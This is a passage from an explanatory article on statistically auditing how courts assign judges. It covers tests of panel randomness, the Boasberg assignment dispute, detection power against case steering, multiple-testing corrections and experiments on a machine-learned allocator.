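The published article runs one test per court and adds a version that removes panels whose three judges had sat together in the previous seven days. This leaves 6,675 panels, and only the Second and Ninth Circuits still fail, with χ² falling to 11.1 in the Ninth. If all 12 courts assigned panels randomly, two or more would fail at the 10% threshold about a third of the time, although two results as extreme as these (p = 0.03 and 0.01) would be rarer. Chilton and Levy prefer their first count, which includes the removed panels, because a court's decision to keep some panels together for longer may itself be non-random. The second version still gives evidence of non-random panels, but the evidence is weaker than in the main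 result.

Even the main result doesn't imply that anyone steered cases, because courts also space out judges' sittings, accommodate holidays and fit around the preferences of semi-retired judges. When Levy later examined five of the courts, no two formed their panels in quite the same way, according to an extract in SCAN's *Are panels really random?* (2017). Levy's *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* argues that courts can have valid reasons to depart from randomness. An auditor can't distinguish these reasons from favouritism unless the court writes them down before forming the panels.

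### Four cases for one judge in Washington

In March 2025 James Boasberg, the chief judge of Washington's federal trial court, received his fourth case involving the Trump administration. President Trump called this "statistically, IMPOSSIBLE", as the Washington Examiner's *Trump slams ‘highly conflicted’ Boasberg for taking on Signal leak case* reported.

Four cases was an unremarkable number for one judge. Wake Up To Politics' *The Supreme Court is Less Predictable Than You Think* cites a count of at least 80 Trump-related cases in the court, which had 25 judges. That is an average of at least 3.2 each, so at least one judge had to receive four or more. If 80 cases were assigned at random with equal odds, any particular judge would get at least four about 40% of the time. The Washington Times (2025) noted that Boasberg had fewer cases against the administration than his colleagues, one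 of whom had at least ten.

In June the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) answered questions from Congress about the four cases. It said the court keeps 14 virtual decks of cards, one for each category of civil case. Each active judge has the same number of cards in a deck, while the chief judge and semi-retired judges may take fewer. The software picks a card from the deck for the category the plaintiff selected. When a deck runs low, the court adds a new set to the remaining cards. Between 20 January and 11 June 2025, Boasberg received 5 of 145 requests for emergency orders, slightly below an equal share among 25 judges.

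These figures show that the pattern was possible, but not that the four draws were honest. The Administrative Office relied on the court's confirmation that staff had followed the procedure. Outsiders can't replay the draws because the court keeps the contents of its decks secret to prevent judge shopping. The court could release each deck's history after a few months, which would let outsiders check past draws with less risk of judge shopping.

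According to the letter, if a plaintiff asks for an emergency order within seven days of filing, the court moves the case into the emergency category without drawing a new judge. This happened to two of Boasberg's four cases. An auditor who grouped those two by their final category would compare them with the wrong deck.

Santa Clara University reports that Helmers and Love, who had studied the Waco patent suits, examined lawsuits against the administration and found "no compelling evidence of ideologically motivated judge shopping". Their finding concerns where plaintiffs filed, not whether the court's software worked properly. The argument resumed when Congressman Eric Swalwell's suit against a Trump housing official also went to Boasberg, according to Fox News.

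### What a balance test can miss

If a clerk steers a single claim to Dunn, the assignment looks the same as a random one, since chance alone would send the claim to Dunn a quarter of the time. Only a draw that outsiders can verify, or a log of the clerk's actions, can expose it. A balance test can detect steering only when it affects a sizeable share of a litigant's claims. The table gives the chance that the test, with four judges at equal odds, flags a litigant when someone sends some of the claims to Dunn and leaves the rest to the draw.

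| Share of claims steered | 200 claims | 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 13% |
| 5% | 15% | 62% |
| 10% | 52% | over 99% |
| 20% | 99% | almost 100% |

When four of 200 claims are steered, the test flags a problem only slightly more often than the 5% of the time it would if none were. An auditor can improve detection by choosing a specific suspicion to test in advance. For example, testing only whether Dunn received too many of Zenith's claims raises the chance of detecting 10% steering among 200 claims from 52% to about 79%.

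A court can also test its auditors. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) does this for another type of audit. It creates artificial cities, makes the decision system fair in some and unfair in others, and counts how often a blind audit classifies them correctly. A court could make copies of its own log, move some of Zenith's claims to Dunn in half of them, and see which copies the auditor flags.

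**False alarms from many traits.** An auditor who checks 20 independent traits at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a trait would need a χ² of 14.3 on 3 degrees of freedom to be flagged, so Zenith's 8.8 would no longer count. This is too strict when traits overlap, as a landlord and its law firm do. A better method is to record the highest χ² among all the traits in each replay, and flag a trait only if its real χ² exceeds 95% of those maximums.

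The auditor can also train a model to predict the judge from all the traits at once. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* did this for the 21 judges in its bail data. The model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for each judge) of 12.69%, compared with 4.76% for random guessing. Duty rotas could produce the same pattern, so this need not mean bias. If the court has logs, the auditor can also train the model on replayed assignments and use its accuracy there as the baseline.

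An auditor can't test for a trait that no record contains. If Zenith files through subsidiaries with different names, its claims may look like those of 50 unrelated landlords. Similarly, checks on company size would have missed the link between hedge funds and bankruptcy judges. Adding ownership registers and similar records can fill some of these gaps.

### Testing a learned allocator

When a trained model chooses the judge, the auditor can experiment on it directly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes this kind of auditing as using experiments to look for discrimination while controlling for other factors that may affect the decision. The auditor needs a working copy of the allocator but not its code. The first check is to run last month's cases through the copy, with the loads and random numbers from the log, and confirm that it picks the same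 judges as the live system did.

The auditor then changes one field at a time. For example, the auditor takes 1,000 of Zenith's past claims and replaces the law firm with one that represents private owners, keeping everything else the same. Suppose 130 claims change judge, and 104 of those move from Costa or Dunn to Adler or Brandt. If the firm's name had no systematic effect, moves in the two directions would be about equally common, and 104 out of 130 would be almost impossible. Equal numbers in both directions could be harmless, for example if the software used the field only to scramble its random numbers. If the allocator calculates odds before drawing a judge, comparing the odds is more precise than comparing the judges drawn.

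Swapping only the firm's name may have no effect on a biased model if it also recognises Zenith by proxies such as its 14-page claims and batch filing. The auditor should change related fields together, preferably by copying all of them from a real private owner's claim in the same category. Invented combinations can be misleading because a model may behave oddly on claims unlike its training data. The leak test on the permitted fields helps the auditor choose which ones to change.

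**Predicted outcomes across judges.** An auditor can also test finished assignments without guessing which fields matter. The auditor trains a separate model to predict the claimant's chance of winning from facts known before the draw, leaving out the judge. If allocation is neutral, the average prediction should be the same for every judge within a group, apart from chance.

In the eviction court, each judge might have 400 claims whose predicted chances have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of each judge's average is 15/√400 = 0.75 points. If Dunn's claims have an average predicted chance of 54% and everyone else's 50%, the gap is more than four standard errors. Dunn is getting the landlords' stronger claims, even if no single trait looks unbalanced. Where the odds differ between cases, the auditor should judge the gap by replay instead.

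The auditor must train the model on different cases from the ones it scores. Otherwise the model can memorise results that the judges influenced, and an honest draw will look biased. Apart from that, a poor model doesn't cause false alarms, because a neutral draw balances any number that depends only on facts from before the draw. But a poor model does make steering easier to miss. Since someone may steer only the most valuable cases, the auditor should repeat the comparison for claims above a certain sum.

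A learned allocator that passes an audit in January can fail one in June if the vendor retrains it in between. *Applied and Filtered* found that disparities in the Barcelona system varied over time and warns against relying on periodic checks alone. A court should run the experiments on every new version before using it, and compare predicted outcomes every quarter. Four quarterly tests at the 5% level would give a neutral allocator a 19% chance of at least one false alarm a year, so each test should use a threshold of about 1.25%.
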